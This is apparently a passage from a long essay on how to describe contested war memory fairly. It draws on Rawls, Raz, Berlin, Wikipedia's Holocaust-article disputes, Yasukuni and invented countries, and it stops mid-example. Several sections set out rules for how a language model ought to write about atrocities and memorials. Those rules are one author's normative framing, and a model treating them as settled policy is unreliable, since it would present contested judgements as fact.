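The Jerusalem Post, which supported the ban on the Israeli-Palestinian book, wrote that the book rested on the idea that there is no objective historical truth. Other critics feared that it would weaken pupils' attachment to their own nation. Shoshana Steinberg, a psychologist on the project team, responded to that fear by telling The Forward that pupils in the trials had become "even more confident that their narrative was right". Her answer should reassure those critics, but it also suggests that presenting the narratives in two columns may teach pupils on each side to defend their own.

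Steinberg gave no numbers, and she said that pupils had felt challenged and wanted to know more about their own side's account. The experiments count against the stronger claim that parallel accounts drive communities apart, since pupils' interest in the other side rose after they read both accounts and fell after they read only one. Pupils can become surer of their own side's account and still want to hear the other. The Northern Irish interviews are still a reason for caution, because they show how readily pupils take from a balanced course whatever supports their own side.

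The charge about truth is stronger, though it applies to only part of what the columns contain. Printing "War of Independence" beside "Nakba" makes sense because both names accurately describe what 1948 meant to the people who use them. But the format also gives disputed factual claims the same standing as memories. The Palestinian chapter on Balfour opens with an offer to the Jews that historians seriously doubt Napoleon ever made, and a pupil who reads about it in a column headed "Palestinian narrative" has no way of knowing this. The format can protect weak claims in the Israeli columns in the same way.

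Defenders can reply that each account was attributed to a community, with no promise that both were true, and that teachers were supposed to raise such questions. This reply is fair to the original project, in which the teachers had written the text themselves. It would not excuse a column that denied a documented massacre, because that would be false balance even if the heading clearly named the source.

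### What a language model can borrow

A model that writes for two communities can use several of these techniques. The authors of the joint books agreed on a sequence of events before they argued about meaning, and an answer can do the same by beginning with a shared chronology. It should be long enough to include the date at which each side likes to start. The answer can then say which facts historians in both countries accept, so that readers don't suppose that everything is in dispute. After that it should say exactly what the disagreement is about, which may be a number, a cause, a person's responsibility or a single word. "Germans and Poles remember 1945 differently" is true but tells a reader almost nothing. A pupil who asks about the removal of Germans from Poland could get this:

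Germany and the Soviet Union invaded Poland in September 1939, and Germany soon began driving Poles out of land it had annexed. In 1945 the Allies moved Poland's borders west. Millions of Germans fled or were forced out of the areas that became Polish, and the authorities moved about 1.6 million Poles west from land the Soviet Union had taken. German and Polish historians agree on these events but have argued for decades about what to call the removal of the Germans. Germans usually say "flight and expulsion". Many Poles object that "expulsion" makes Poland look like the culprit and leaves out the war that Germany had started. The joint German-Polish textbook mostly uses "forced resettlement" for both peoples.

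A model can't reproduce the negotiation behind the joint textbooks, in which a Polish author could refuse a German sentence or a French author could send back a chapter. It can write an Israeli column and a Palestinian column in a few seconds, but the same system produces both, and no Israeli or Palestinian has approved either. The model also can't claim the trust that Grosse's pupils gave to a book by authors from both countries. Its version of "the Palestinian view" may be a blend of what Palestinians wrote and what others wrote about them. It should therefore take each side's position from named historians, textbooks or officials on that side, and attribute it to them.

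Chatbot users also usually have no teacher. The blank lines in the Israeli-Palestinian book were for pupils whose teacher would read their replies and could correct a mistake the next day. A chatbot user may stop after the first paragraph or paste one of two columns into a speech, so any correction has to appear right next to the claim it corrects. Similarly, a class can learn from reading a conservative and a socialist obituary of Bismarck together, but if a model writes each one for a different user, both users get a one-sided obituary.

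## What neutrality can mean between opposed memories

A language model that answers each user separately needs a rule for treating them all fairly. Most people would ask it to be neutral, but they use that word in at least five senses, and a text can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see, because no reader is related to anyone in it. Two countries, Arvenia and Tolmar, fought over the border town of Lesk in 1921, and an Arvenian captain called Ilvar captured it. Arvenians have put up statues of him, and their schoolbooks teach that he liberated Lesk and that everyone who died there was an enemy fighter. Tolmari schoolbooks teach that he murdered 900 civilians. In the 1990s archaeologists exhumed 412 bodies, many of them women and children with gunshot wounds from close range. Historians in both countries now accept that Ilvar's men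 killed about 400 civilians.

### Five meanings of neutrality

A writer who understands neutrality as silence leaves Ilvar out or declines to discuss him. This offends few people at the time, but an Arvenian pupil who asks about the statue and gets no answer still walks past it every morning. Silence leaves each reader with the story their own side tells, and it helps the side with more monuments.

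Giving both sides equal space produces two matching sentences: "Arvenians say that Ilvar liberated Lesk from enemy fighters. Tolmaris say that he murdered 900 civilians." This is false balance, which presents a well-established account and a discredited one as equally sound. Evidence from the graves refutes the Arvenian claim about the dead, while the Tolmari claim is right about the crime but wrong about the number. Equal space also rewards exaggeration. If Tolmari schoolbooks raised their figure to 2,000, readers who assume the truth lies in the middle would raise their own estimates.

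A writer who follows due weight goes by the reliable sources: "Ilvar's men captured Lesk and killed about 400 civilians. Arvenian schoolbooks deny this, and Tolmari ones more than double the number." This works well for the killings but badly for whether Ilvar deserves a statue, because no source is reliable about that in the way an exhumation report is reliable about deaths. Counting scholars' opinions instead would favor the country with more universities.

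Attribution works better for the statue, because a writer can report that Arvenians call Ilvar a liberator and explain why. But using it for the graves would make them sound like a matter of opinion. Attribution also doesn't determine whom to quote. A writer could quote a careful professor from one country and a furious blogger from the other without writing anything false.

Finally, a writer can apply the same procedure to both countries. This might mean stating what physical evidence confirms, attributing praise and blame, and including the date each side's story starts. For Lesk, the result undermines the Arvenian account more than the Tolmari one because the evidence does. But a writer can also apply a bad rule evenly. For example, "use only official figures" treats the two governments alike but leaves readers to choose between zero and 900.

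### Neutral aims and neutral effects

An Arvenian might reply that a procedure which damages one country's story more than the other's is not neutral. Political philosophers have had a similar argument about the state. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how a government could be fair to citizens with different religions and moral outlooks. He accepted neutrality of aim, under which the state does nothing intended to favour one outlook over another. He gave up neutrality of effect, under which laws would leave every outlook equally strong, because he thought it impracticable. A law protecting free speech, for example, makes life harder for a sect that keeps its members from hearing other opinions, even if no legislator had the sect in mind.

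Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher who taught at Oxford, thought this made neutrality too easy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he defined neutrality as helping or hindering the parties to an equal degree, and doing so for that reason, but then argued that the idea fails. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) describes his main example, Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country. Suppose it could have supplied a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Sending the commodity would have broken its neutrality as most people understand the word, but if failing to help counts as hindering, so would keeping it. Whether Uruguay stayed neutral depends on the baseline for the comparison, and Raz held that there are always several baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

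The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski objected that warring states plan around what they can reasonably expect from others, so a country that carries on as expected hinders nobody. Iwasa answers that expectations vary with people's assumptions, which is certainly true of war memory. An Arvenian expects an encyclopedia to describe a liberator and a Tolmari expects it to describe a murderer, so their expectations can't supply a shared baseline.

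Iwasa adds an arithmetical argument. If one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, the state can stay equally far from both by providing 1. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, that amount favours the third, and no other amount is equally far from all three. The state can make the distances nearly equal only by providing an extreme amount, such as 1,000 units, which nobody wants. Opinions about a war don't lie along a line like this, but a writer describing Bandera faces a similar problem. Ukrainians, Poles, Jews and Russians all have a stake in the description, and no wording is equally distant from all of them unless it is too vague to be useful to any.

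In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2012) proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a policy to accommodate each outlook equally, regardless of the intentions behind it or its effects. A town that opens a field to any team sport on the same terms treats softball and cricket alike, even if too few residents like cricket to play a match. Neutrality of intentions would be too permissive, because legislators with no opinion on whether a religion is true could make it the official one for the sake of public order and still count as neutral. Neutrality of effects would be too strict, since almost no policy could satisfy it.

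Neutrality of treatment is close to the idea of one procedure for all, and it suits writing because readers can check it without knowing the author's intentions. They can see, for example, that an author calls one side's dead "victims" and the other side's "losses". Patten also accepts that neutrality rests on a non-neutral value, that people should have a fair chance to live by their own outlook. Other considerations can outweigh it, and it doesn't protect outlooks that would deny other people the same chance. *Neutrality, Political*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise concludes that a principle that rests on some values can't require neutrality about all of them.

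### Isaiah Berlin and value pluralism

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a British philosopher, gave the best-known account of why fair-minded people go on disagreeing. He rejected what he called monism, the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. He argued instead for value pluralism, the view that there are several real values, which can conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mercy and justice among his examples. They can clash even when nobody has misunderstood either one.

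Disputes about war memory often involve a conflict between loyalty to one's own dead, justice for victims, and peace. South Africa's truth commission could grant amnesty to perpetrators who fully disclosed political crimes. In 1996 the family of Steve Biko, an activist who had died in 1977 after policemen beat him, joined other families in challenging the amnesty in court because they wanted trials. The judges upheld it, partly because the peaceful end of apartheid had depended on it. A pluralist can think the judges chose reasonably and the families still lost something they were right to want. An account that presents the families merely as an obstacle to reconciliation treats peace as the only value involved.

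Critics have often said that pluralism is just relativism. Berlin replied that a relativist treats a moral disagreement as if one person liked coffee white and the other liked it black, leaving nothing to discuss. He believed that people can understand and argue about the values of very different societies, and that a shared core of human values limits what anyone may accept as decent. His claim that values are incommensurable is the weak point in this reply. If he meant only that there is no single measure for all values, people can still weigh them in a particular case. If he meant that values cannot be compared at all, every choice between them is arbitrary and pluralism is no different from relativism in practice. His writings allow both readings, but the milder one fits better with his view that the first duty in any such conflict is to avoid extreme suffering, since that view already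 ranks avoiding suffering above other aims.

On either reading, pluralism concerns values and has no bearing on how many people died at Lesk. A government might postpone a ceremony to keep peace with its neighbour, and a pluralist could defend the decision, but the value of peace doesn't change a death toll of 400 to 200. A writer who offers Arvenians and Tolmaris "two truths" about the death toll is treating a question of evidence as a conflict of values.

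### Wikipedia's policy and its failures

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have tried to apply a written neutrality rule to almost every recorded war. An early version of the site's neutral point of view policy required them to represent all sides fairly and not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Co-founder Jimmy Wales recommended attributing views to the people who hold them, arguing that what people believe is itself a matter of fact. Taken literally, the early rule would stop an article on Lesk from stating that civilians died there. The current policy avoids this by requiring editors to weigh views by their prominence in reliable sources, and it forbids presenting opinions as facts or established facts as opinions. OpenAI's written rule on objectivity also gives special weight to reliable sources.

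The policy can only work as well as the people who do the weighing. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, the historians Grabowski and Klein (2023) examined 25 articles on the Holocaust in Poland and nearly 300 pages where editors discuss and dispute their work, and interviewed editors. They concluded that a small, committed group had spent about a decade moving the English Wikipedia towards the version of events Polish nationalists prefer. By their account, articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles did to rescue Jews, and inflated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz had reported in 2019 that for some fifteen years Wikipedia described gas chambers in a Warsaw camp where the Germans had supposedly killed 200,000 Poles. The camp was real, but historians have found no good evidence of the gas chambers.

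Some of the editors whom Grabowski and Klein criticised rejected the essay and disputed its examples. Others in the community took it seriously, including Nathan TeBlunthuis, who reviewed it in Wikipedia's community newspaper and accepted its main finding (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023). Wikipedia's elected arbitrators had restricted editors in this area to academic sources in 2019, and in 2023 they barred some of them from the subject. But the arbitrators rule on editors' conduct rather than articles' content, so a patient and polite editor can distort an article for a long time.

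Due weight is harder to judge when a state pays for the sources. Grabowski and Klein report that Poland's Institute of National Remembrance had more than 2,500 employees in 2020, and they accuse it of working to clear the country's reputation. An institution of that size can fill a bibliography by itself, so an editor who counts publications instead of independent researchers will overestimate the support for its view. The editor also can't judge a source by its publisher alone, since the same institute confirmed in 2002 that Poles had carried out the murders at Jedwabne.

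Smaller editions of Wikipedia are easier for a group to take over. A 2021 assessment published by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, found that a group of administrators had controlled the Croatian edition for most of the previous decade and had allowed articles to minimise the crimes of the Ustasha. The Ustasha was the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as an ally of Germany. The Croatian edition had a neutrality policy too, but few editors were left who would invoke it against the administrators.

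Klein fears that ChatGPT will pass on such distortions, according to The Panther's *Two university professors uncover decade of corruption in Wikipedia's historical accounts*. A Wikipedia reader who doubts a sentence can open the talk page and see that editors have been arguing about it, but someone who reads the same sentence in a chatbot's answer usually sees no sign of the dispute.

### Agonistic memory

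Wikipedia's editors look for wording that everyone can accept. Cento Bull and Hansen (2016), in *On agonistic memory*, doubt that such agreement is a good aim for public memory. They build on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is permanent in politics and that democracies should turn enemies into adversaries instead of hoping for harmony.

DisTerrMem, a research project on disputed territories, summarises three ways of remembering. Antagonistic memory presents the past as a moral struggle between two peoples, one of which is an enemy to destroy. Cosmopolitan memory presents it as a moral struggle between abstract systems, such as democracy and dictatorship, and shows sympathy for everyone who suffered. Agonistic memory presents it as a social and political struggle for dominance, and takes account of people's passions and choices.

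The schoolbooks in Arvenia and Tolmar are antagonistic. A cosmopolitan memorial at Lesk would commemorate all victims of nationalism, but an Arvenian visitor might notice that it never explains why her great-grandfather followed Ilvar. An agonistic exhibition could pair a survivor's account of the shooting with a letter in which one of Ilvar's soldiers describes losing his farm. Its curators might also ask who pays for the statues now and what they hope to gain.

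Cento Bull and Hansen argue that cosmopolitan memory has failed to stop populist neo-nationalist movements in Europe from building new antagonistic memories. Nienass (2025) writes that memory scholars have had to reckon with this argument ever since. In practice, the agonistic approach has had limited reach. Cento Bull and Clarke (2020) studied responses to two disputed memorials, one challenged by progressives and the other by the populist right, and found agonistic moments among counter-memorials that mostly remained cosmopolitan.

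Agonism calls for caution because an open contest over the past favours whoever has more museums and broadcasters, and an explanation of why men killed can easily become an excuse for them. It also works only after the facts are settled, since a false claim, such as that no civilians died at Lesk, is not a political vision that deserves to compete. A language model can usefully take from agonism the practice of explaining why people joined, fought and killed, in terms they would have recognised, without softening what they did.

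### Approximating neutrality in AI systems

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply the philosophical doubts to language models in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since the centre is also a position, and that doing nothing favours the stronger side. They add that training text and the people who rate answers have biases, and that because a model's choice of words is partly random, even a model that was neutral on average could sometimes give a biased answer. They still think developers should approximate neutrality, because it respects users' right to make up their own minds, and they propose eight techniques for doing so.

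| Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | The model answers a related question instead | Users get confused, and a stray fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Long answers, with a risk of false balance |
| Output transparency | The model labels its answer as biased | The bias can still influence people |
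| Uniform neutrality | The model gives consistent answers whoever asks | Less adaptation to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own bias | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Users who know about a bias may still absorb it |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different biases | Contradictory answers and more misinformation |

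Fisher and colleagues take encouragement from Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. On Iwasa's reading, though, Raz denied that a state could even approximate neutrality among its citizens' ideas of a good life. The table partly supports his doubts. Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict, so they can't both be steps towards a single goal. It is more accurate to treat the eight techniques as separate aims, such as consistency or openness, that developers have to choose between. For war memory, reflective neutrality is the worst choice, since an AI system would then tell the Arvenian and the Tolmari what their own schoolbooks already teach them.

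The same paper tested several models available in early 2025, partly by asking for their opinions on statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers thought a model should answer these questions directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6 percent of the time, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a range of views in 68.8 percent of its answers. Newer models have replaced both, and GPT-4o itself classified the answers, with people checking only a small sample. The result still shows how models can extend a balanced approach to questions that don't call for it.

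*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) starts from the idea that a model should serve people with different values, and describes three ways of doing so. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

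Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but dangerous for writing history. A model that matched the opinions Milanović found among Bosnian Serbs would acknowledge a crime at Srebrenica only about one time in five. Steerability lets an Arvenian teacher ask how Ilvar's admirers see him. That is a fair request as long as the answer labels the perspective as theirs and doesn't deny the killings to make their view more convincing.

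Overton pluralism suits questions of honour and judgement best. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary training may already encourage it to some extent, because longer answers tend to include several perspectives. Earlier systems combined the output of models trained on different communities, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to produce several perspectives. Neither approach settles which views are reasonable. In a country where most people deny a massacre, denial lies inside the Overton window, so a developer has to exclude claims that the evidence refutes before asking the model for the range of views.

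### The symmetry test, step by step

The symmetry test checks whether a writer would follow the same wording rule if the two communities changed places. Suppose Arvenian schoolbooks also describe an earlier crime, in which Tolmari troops burned the village of Osk in 1920 and killed 200 people. An Arvenian complains that an article calls Lesk a massacre but describes Osk much more cautiously. The writer can check the complaint in five steps.

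1. **Write down the rule behind the wording.** Here it might be "Use 'massacre' without attribution when armed men killed many unarmed people and physical evidence confirms it."
2. **Find the closest case on the other side.** The Arvenian has already supplied one, which is Osk.
3. **Exchange the names and keep the evidence.** Imagine that Tolmari troops had captured Lesk and that the 412 bodies were Arvenian. A writer who would now add "in the heat of battle" has been following some other rule.
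4. **Compare the real evidence.** The only source for Osk is a report that the Arvenian army issued that week. Archaeologists have searched the site without finding graves, and nobody has produced a list of names.
5. **Let the wording differ where the evidence does, and give the reason.** "Arvenian troops massacred about 400 civilians at Lesk in 1921. The Arvenian army reported that Tolmari troops had killed 200 people at Osk a year earlier, but searches have found no graves there."

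The two sentences treat the countries differently and still pass, because the writer applied the same rule to both. If somebody found a mass grave at Osk, the writer would have to change the second sentence. The reason for missing evidence also matters. If Tolmar had forbidden the search, the article should mention it, since a government could otherwise protect its reputation by forbidding searches. Ukraine's ban on Polish searches between 2017 and 2024 shows that this can happen.

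Under uniform neutrality, as Fisher and colleagues define it, a model should give consistent answers to different users, which the symmetry test also requires. But they also suggest that a model asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Barack Obama. Applied to commanders, that would require similar warmth towards one who protected prisoners and one who shot them. The symmetry test requires only that a model judge both by the same standard, so it can describe them very differently if their records differ.

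A text can pass this test and still be bad, as when a writer calls every massacre an "incident". The test also has to cover more than word choice, because an article can use "massacre" for both sides and still name only one side's dead, or describe one village in a paragraph and the other in a clause.

### Whether a writer may stay neutral on atrocity

Wikipedia's policy gives the example that an article shouldn't state in its own voice that genocide is evil, though it may quote someone who calls it that. There is a good case for this restraint. Readers who learn that soldiers shot children at close range don't need an encyclopedia to tell them it was wrong. Open condemnation can also drive away the people who most need the facts, such as those who already think a court is biased against their nation. Writers also tend to condemn selectively, and avoiding judgmental adjectives keeps them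 from misleading readers by calling one side's killings "monstrous" and the other's "tragic".

Berlin, by contrast, held that people ordinarily think of one another as making choices, and that this way of thinking already involves moral judgement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Readers therefore won't see an account written in morally neutral terms as neutral. For example, a Tolmari reader who sees "Four hundred people lost their lives at Lesk" will suspect the writer of protecting Ilvar, because the sentence could also describe an epidemic.

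Patten's account of neutrality supports Berlin here. If writers should be neutral because everyone should have a fair chance to live by their own outlook, they can't be neutral about the view that soldiers may kill people for belonging to the wrong nation, since that view denies the victims that chance.

The strongest practical argument for silence comes from humanitarian work. In October 1942 the leaders of the International Committee of the Red Cross decided against a public appeal that would have touched on the deportation of civilians. One concern was that it could endanger the organisation's work for prisoners of war. The Red Cross has since called its response to the Holocaust a failure. Any defence of the decision has to rest on the work for prisoners, and a chatbot describing a massacre of 1921 has no such work to protect.

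The two positions are closer than they seem. The case for restraint is mostly about avoiding adjectives and lectures, and a model can do that while still making clear who did what to whom, which is the main concern of the case against restraint. For example, it can write that Ilvar's men murdered about 400 civilians, leave out "monstrous", and answer yes if a user asks whether the killings were wrong. It can stay neutral on whether Arvenians should take down the statue, which is a question of honour.

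Some cases remain hard even when the facts are clear. The American atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 killed tens of thousands of civilians. People who agree that it is wrong to kill civilians still argue about whether the hope of ending the war could justify the attack, so a writer should set out the main arguments on each side. But a writer who treats Hiroshima as an open moral question and Japan's bombing of the Chinese city of Chongqing as a plain crime needs a reason other than which country carried out the attack.

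## Respect for mourners and victims, and the writing of memorial texts

Many people who ask a language model for help with a memorial text lost a relative in the war. They may want a eulogy, a speech for the yearly ceremony, an inscription or a label for the village museum. A fair summary of the evidence would not help them much at a graveside. But the text may also reach people who lost relatives on the other side, some of them killed by the soldiers it honours.

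### Who has a duty to remember

An Israeli colonel once admitted that he couldn't remember the name of a soldier who had died under his command, and the public took offence. According to a review published by the Hoover Institution, this was because people expect comrades in arms to care about each other, and the colonel had unwittingly shown that he no longer cared.

The story comes from the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, who uses it in *The Ethics of Memory* to ask whether anyone has a duty to remember. He distinguishes thick relations, which depend on shared memories, from thin ones, which rest only on shared humanity. People have thick relations with their family, friends, neighbours and nation, and thin relations with strangers. Margalit argues that remembering is part of caring, so people owe it to those with whom they have thick relations, but generally not to strangers. He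 makes an exception for radical evil. When a crime attacks the idea of a shared humanity, he thinks everyone ought to remember the victims.

This account explains why a mother and a historian can owe different things to the same dead soldier. It explains less well what a community owes to people it has killed. Suppose soldiers from one town shoot a few prisoners from a neighbouring country. The town has no thick relation with the prisoners, and the crime may be too small to count as radical evil, but the town surely has more reason to remember them than a town on another continent does. Plausibly, being responsible for a death also creates a duty to remember it, whether or not anyone in the town cares about the victim.

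A language model can help people remember their dead. When it writes a eulogy for a soldier, it should avoid phrases that would suit any soldier. It should ask for the soldier's name and what the family remembers about them, and it should never invent a detail to make the text more moving.

### The case for forgetting

David Rieff, an American writer who reported on the war in Bosnia, doubts that remembering is always a duty. Murray (2016), in *Book Review*, says Rieff's *In Praise of Forgetting* is about whether remembrance sometimes worsens violence, prevents reconciliation or gets in the way of justice. Like Halbwachs and Nora, Rieff separates memory from history, and he told WNYC Studios that memory is about "how we use the past for the purposes of the present". He also rejects the philosopher George Santayana's warning that people who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat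 it, because he thinks the historical record suggests otherwise.

According to the History News Network, he criticizes the belief that people have an ethical duty to keep alive a legacy of "oppression, defeat, injustice, and grievance". He does not recommend forgetting the past in general.

Gulf News' *In Praise of Forgetting by David Rieff* raises two objections to Rieff's case for forgetting. The first is that asking victims to set aside their grievances is delicate. Japanese nationalists who tell Koreans to get over the war only offend them further. The second is that pursuing justice doesn't always endanger peace. The Dayton agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995 even though the Yugoslavia tribunal had already indicted the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić.

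The first objection shows that it matters who proposes forgetting. A survivor may decide to stop attending the yearly ceremony, but when the perpetrators' side suggests ending it, they serve their own interest. Rieff's argument is strongest against ceremonies that renew a grievance every year, and much weaker against keeping records. A government can cancel a parade and still keep the names of the dead in an archive. If a user wants a speech urging a village to end its annual march, a model can make that case well without denying or minimizing the event the march commemorates.

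### Honouring people who did wrong

Remembering someone is different from honouring them. The philosophers Archer and Matheson argue in *Honouring and Admiring the Immoral* that an honour usually presents a person as someone others ought to admire, whatever the people giving it feel. Pedestals and public attention are scarce, so a town that puts up a statue out of gratitude still tells everyone who walks past that the man deserves admiration.

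Archer and Matheson accept that a person can be both admirable and immoral. Admiration for a brave officer may be fitting, meaning that it responds to something excellent he did. Expressing it can still be wrong, because an honour may condone his crimes or disrespect his victims, even if those who grant it intend neither. They therefore distinguish what people intend by an honour from its public meaning, which is what others can reasonably take it to mean in its setting. They also draw on the philosopher Johannes Schulz, who argues that a statue degrades a group when it expresses a disrespectful ideology connected with that group's past or present oppression.

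*Is it wrong to topple statues and rename schools?* (Burch-Brown, 2017) defends removing some statues. Burch-Brown belonged to a campaign in Bristol, England, to change how the city commemorates Edward Colston, who invested in the slave trade. She argues mainly that statues and place names confer honour and show who has authority in a community, and that it is wrong to honour people who committed grave injustices.

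Opponents reply that removal erases history. Burch-Brown answers that anyone who removes or keeps a name has a duty of non-erasure, which means making sure the decision doesn't hide the past. Her example is a Paris street once named after Antoine Richepanse, a general who helped to re-establish slavery in 1802. The street is now named after a musician whose mother had been enslaved, and a plaque explains the change. Opponents also object that critics judge the dead by modern standards. She accepts that ignorance may reduce a person's blame, but points out that it doesn't reduce what the victims suffered. Others fear that one removal will lead to thousands. She replies that places serve different purposes, so a town might rename a school, where children form their sense of who they are, but keep a street's name.

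She finds it harder to answer the objection that removals polarise people who see the statue as part of their identity. Lim and Lai (2024), in *Objectionable Commemorations*, report the common reply that the anxieties of a statue's admirers don't clearly outweigh those of the people it demeans. That is a good answer about fairness, but it doesn't show that a removal will improve relations between the two groups. Explanatory plaques are a popular compromise, though Lim and Lai note that passers-by easily miss them.

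Philosophers also disagree about mixed cases. According to Stemplowska's *Salient Commemoration*, Helen Frowe would extend the ban on public statues to people who committed serious wrongs but also did a great deal of good. Archer and Matheson prefer to decide case by case. They warn against reducing a person to one trait or action, good or bad, which they call the vice of globalism. Their alternative is focused admiration, which honours an achievement and makes clear that it honours nothing else. They think statues are bad at this and ceremonies better. For example, a remembrance ceremony could honour Winston Churchill for his part in defeating the Nazis and also discuss his wrongs during the war.

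Two problems arise when the achievement is military. Archer and Matheson cite experiments in which people could separate a public figure's performance from his misconduct, and were more likely to do so after reading a short text that encouraged it. But they found this harder when the misconduct was closely related to the performance, and killing prisoners is much closer to soldiering than tax evasion is to football. The philosopher Anja Berninger raises the second problem in *Commemorating Public Figures*. She doubts that anyone can admire an act in isolation, because an act is admirable only if the person had good reasons for it. If soldiers held a town out of hatred for the enemy, their courage looks less admirable. However, this limits what a speaker can say about the soldiers' characters more than it limits gratitude, since people who escaped because soldiers held a road can thank them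 without knowing all their motives.

### Yasukuni Shrine

Yasukuni, a Shinto shrine in central Tokyo, honours more than 2.4 million people who died serving Japan. Emperor Meiji founded it in 1869 for those who had died for the imperial cause. It holds no graves, according to Hernández (2026) in *A look at the history and beliefs behind Japan’s controversial shrine*. Its priests enshrine the dead as kami, or sacred spirits. The enshrined include soldiers, battlefield nurses and students who worked in war production.

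In 1978 the head priest of Yasukuni Shrine secretly enshrined fourteen men whom the Allies had accused of Class A crimes, meaning planning and waging the war. The historian Akiko Takenaka writes in *How did war criminals come to be enshrined at Yasukuni Shrine?* that seven of them had been hanged and five had died while serving their sentences. The other two had died before the Tokyo court reached a verdict. One of the seven was Hideki Tojo, the prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. The public learned of the enshrinement from newspapers in April 1979. Emperor Hirohito, who had last visited in 1975, never went again.

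Many Chinese and Korean critics think a Japanese leader who prays at Yasukuni shows too little remorse for the invasion and colonisation of their countries. Toshiei Mizuochi, who leads Japan's main association of war-bereaved families, goes there to visit his father, a sailor who died in a bombing six days before the war ended. He told Hernández that he sees his father's face whenever he puts his hands together in prayer. Soldiers used to tell their families to come and meet them at Yasukuni, and many families have no grave to visit because the remains of about a million of the Japanese who died overseas have not been brought home. Relatives come to the shrine to tell the dead about a new job, a wedding or a birth.

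Some of the shrine's critics are bereaved too. Korean and Taiwanese families, as well as Japanese Christians and Buddhists, have objected that the priests enshrined their relatives without consent. Several sued to have their relatives removed, but Japanese judges have refused to order it.

A visit to the shrine can have a public meaning that differs from its intended one. Mizuochi intends to mourn his father, and a writer who calls him a militarist for it misjudges him. A prime minister may intend the same thing, but he represents the state that Tojo once led, and people in Seoul can reasonably take his visit as a statement about the war. The museum beside the shrine makes it harder to separate mourning from endorsement. According to Hernández, scholars have pointed out that its account of Japan's military history leaves out what China and Korea experienced under Japanese rule. The historian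 John Breen writes that the museum commemorates "a war that was only ever glorious". The omission is misleading because a visitor could read every label, find no false sentence, and leave believing that nearly all the war's victims were Japanese.

Several proposals would let people mourn without honouring Tojo. One is to remove the Class A men from the shrine or enshrine them separately. *Yasukuni Shrine and Japan's War Dead* warns that this might only move the argument to the many Class B and C war criminals. The priests enshrined those men in 1959, according to *Popes, Bishops and War Criminals*. Others want the state to build a secular memorial. The government already holds a secular service for the war dead every 15 August, which usually passes without controversy. This is good evidence that Japan's neighbours object to honouring particular men rather than to Japanese grief. But a new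 memorial might not satisfy families whose fathers promised to meet them at Yasukuni.

### Writing in someone else's voice

A sincere assertion is a statement that a speaker presents as true and invites others to rely on. An actor who announces on stage that he has killed the king isn't lying, because the audience knows he is performing. A model that drafts a speech for a mayor is also performing, so it can write "I am proud of our soldiers" without claiming to have soldiers or feel pride. It can also praise people more warmly than it would if a user asked for its own assessment.

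When a mayor delivers a memorial speech drafted by a model, she presents it as her own, and the audience believes what she says. If the draft contains a false claim, her listeners will take it as sincere, and she may not know it is false. A human ghostwriter who knowingly included it would share the blame for misleading them. A model should therefore judge a draft by what its final audience will believe, as well as by whether the user understands the arrangement.

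Someone who honours Nelson Mandela while knowing about his flaws seems to believe both that he was admirable in every way and that he wasn't. Berninger suggests resolving this contradiction by treating commemoration as an elaborate form of pretend play about a partly fictional Mandela, which people keep strictly separate from history. This may well describe how an informed adult experiences some ceremonies, but it is a poor excuse for a false speech. Pretence is harmless only when everybody knows about it, and a child at the ceremony doesn't know, nor does someone who later reads the text on the town's website.

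Every memorial text leaves things out, and most omissions mislead nobody. An omission is misleading if it would lead an ordinary listener to a false conclusion, which depends partly on the kind of text. Mourners at a funeral expect affection and don't mistake a eulogy for a complete biography. Museum visitors read labels to find out what happened, so labels have to meet a historian's standard. An inscription has room for only a few words, may stand for a century, and has no speaker for readers to question. Models need to take particular care with all of these, because in tests they have written less factual text when asked for memorial formats.

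### One speech in three versions

Suppose that Arvenia and Tolmar, the two invented countries that fought over Lesk in 1921, went to war again in 1994. That April, Arvenia's Third Company held a bridge at the town of Varn for nine days while 4,000 residents escaped. Thirty-one of its members died. On 20 April, the day after the fighting there ended, survivors of the company shot seventeen Tolmari prisoners at a brickworks. Investigators exhumed the prisoners' bodies, and an Arvenian court convicted four soldiers of murder.

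The mayor of Varn asks a model for a warm two-minute speech in honour of the Third Company, to give at the yearly ceremony beside its monument. She supplies some details about the dead but doesn't mention the prisoners. All three versions begin like this:

> Thirty-two years ago this month, the Third Company held the bridge behind me for nine days. While they held it, four thousand people got out of Varn. Some of you left in your mothers' arms. Thirty-one members of the company died here. The youngest, Pavel Orr, was nineteen, and his mother is sitting in the front row.

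The first version continues:

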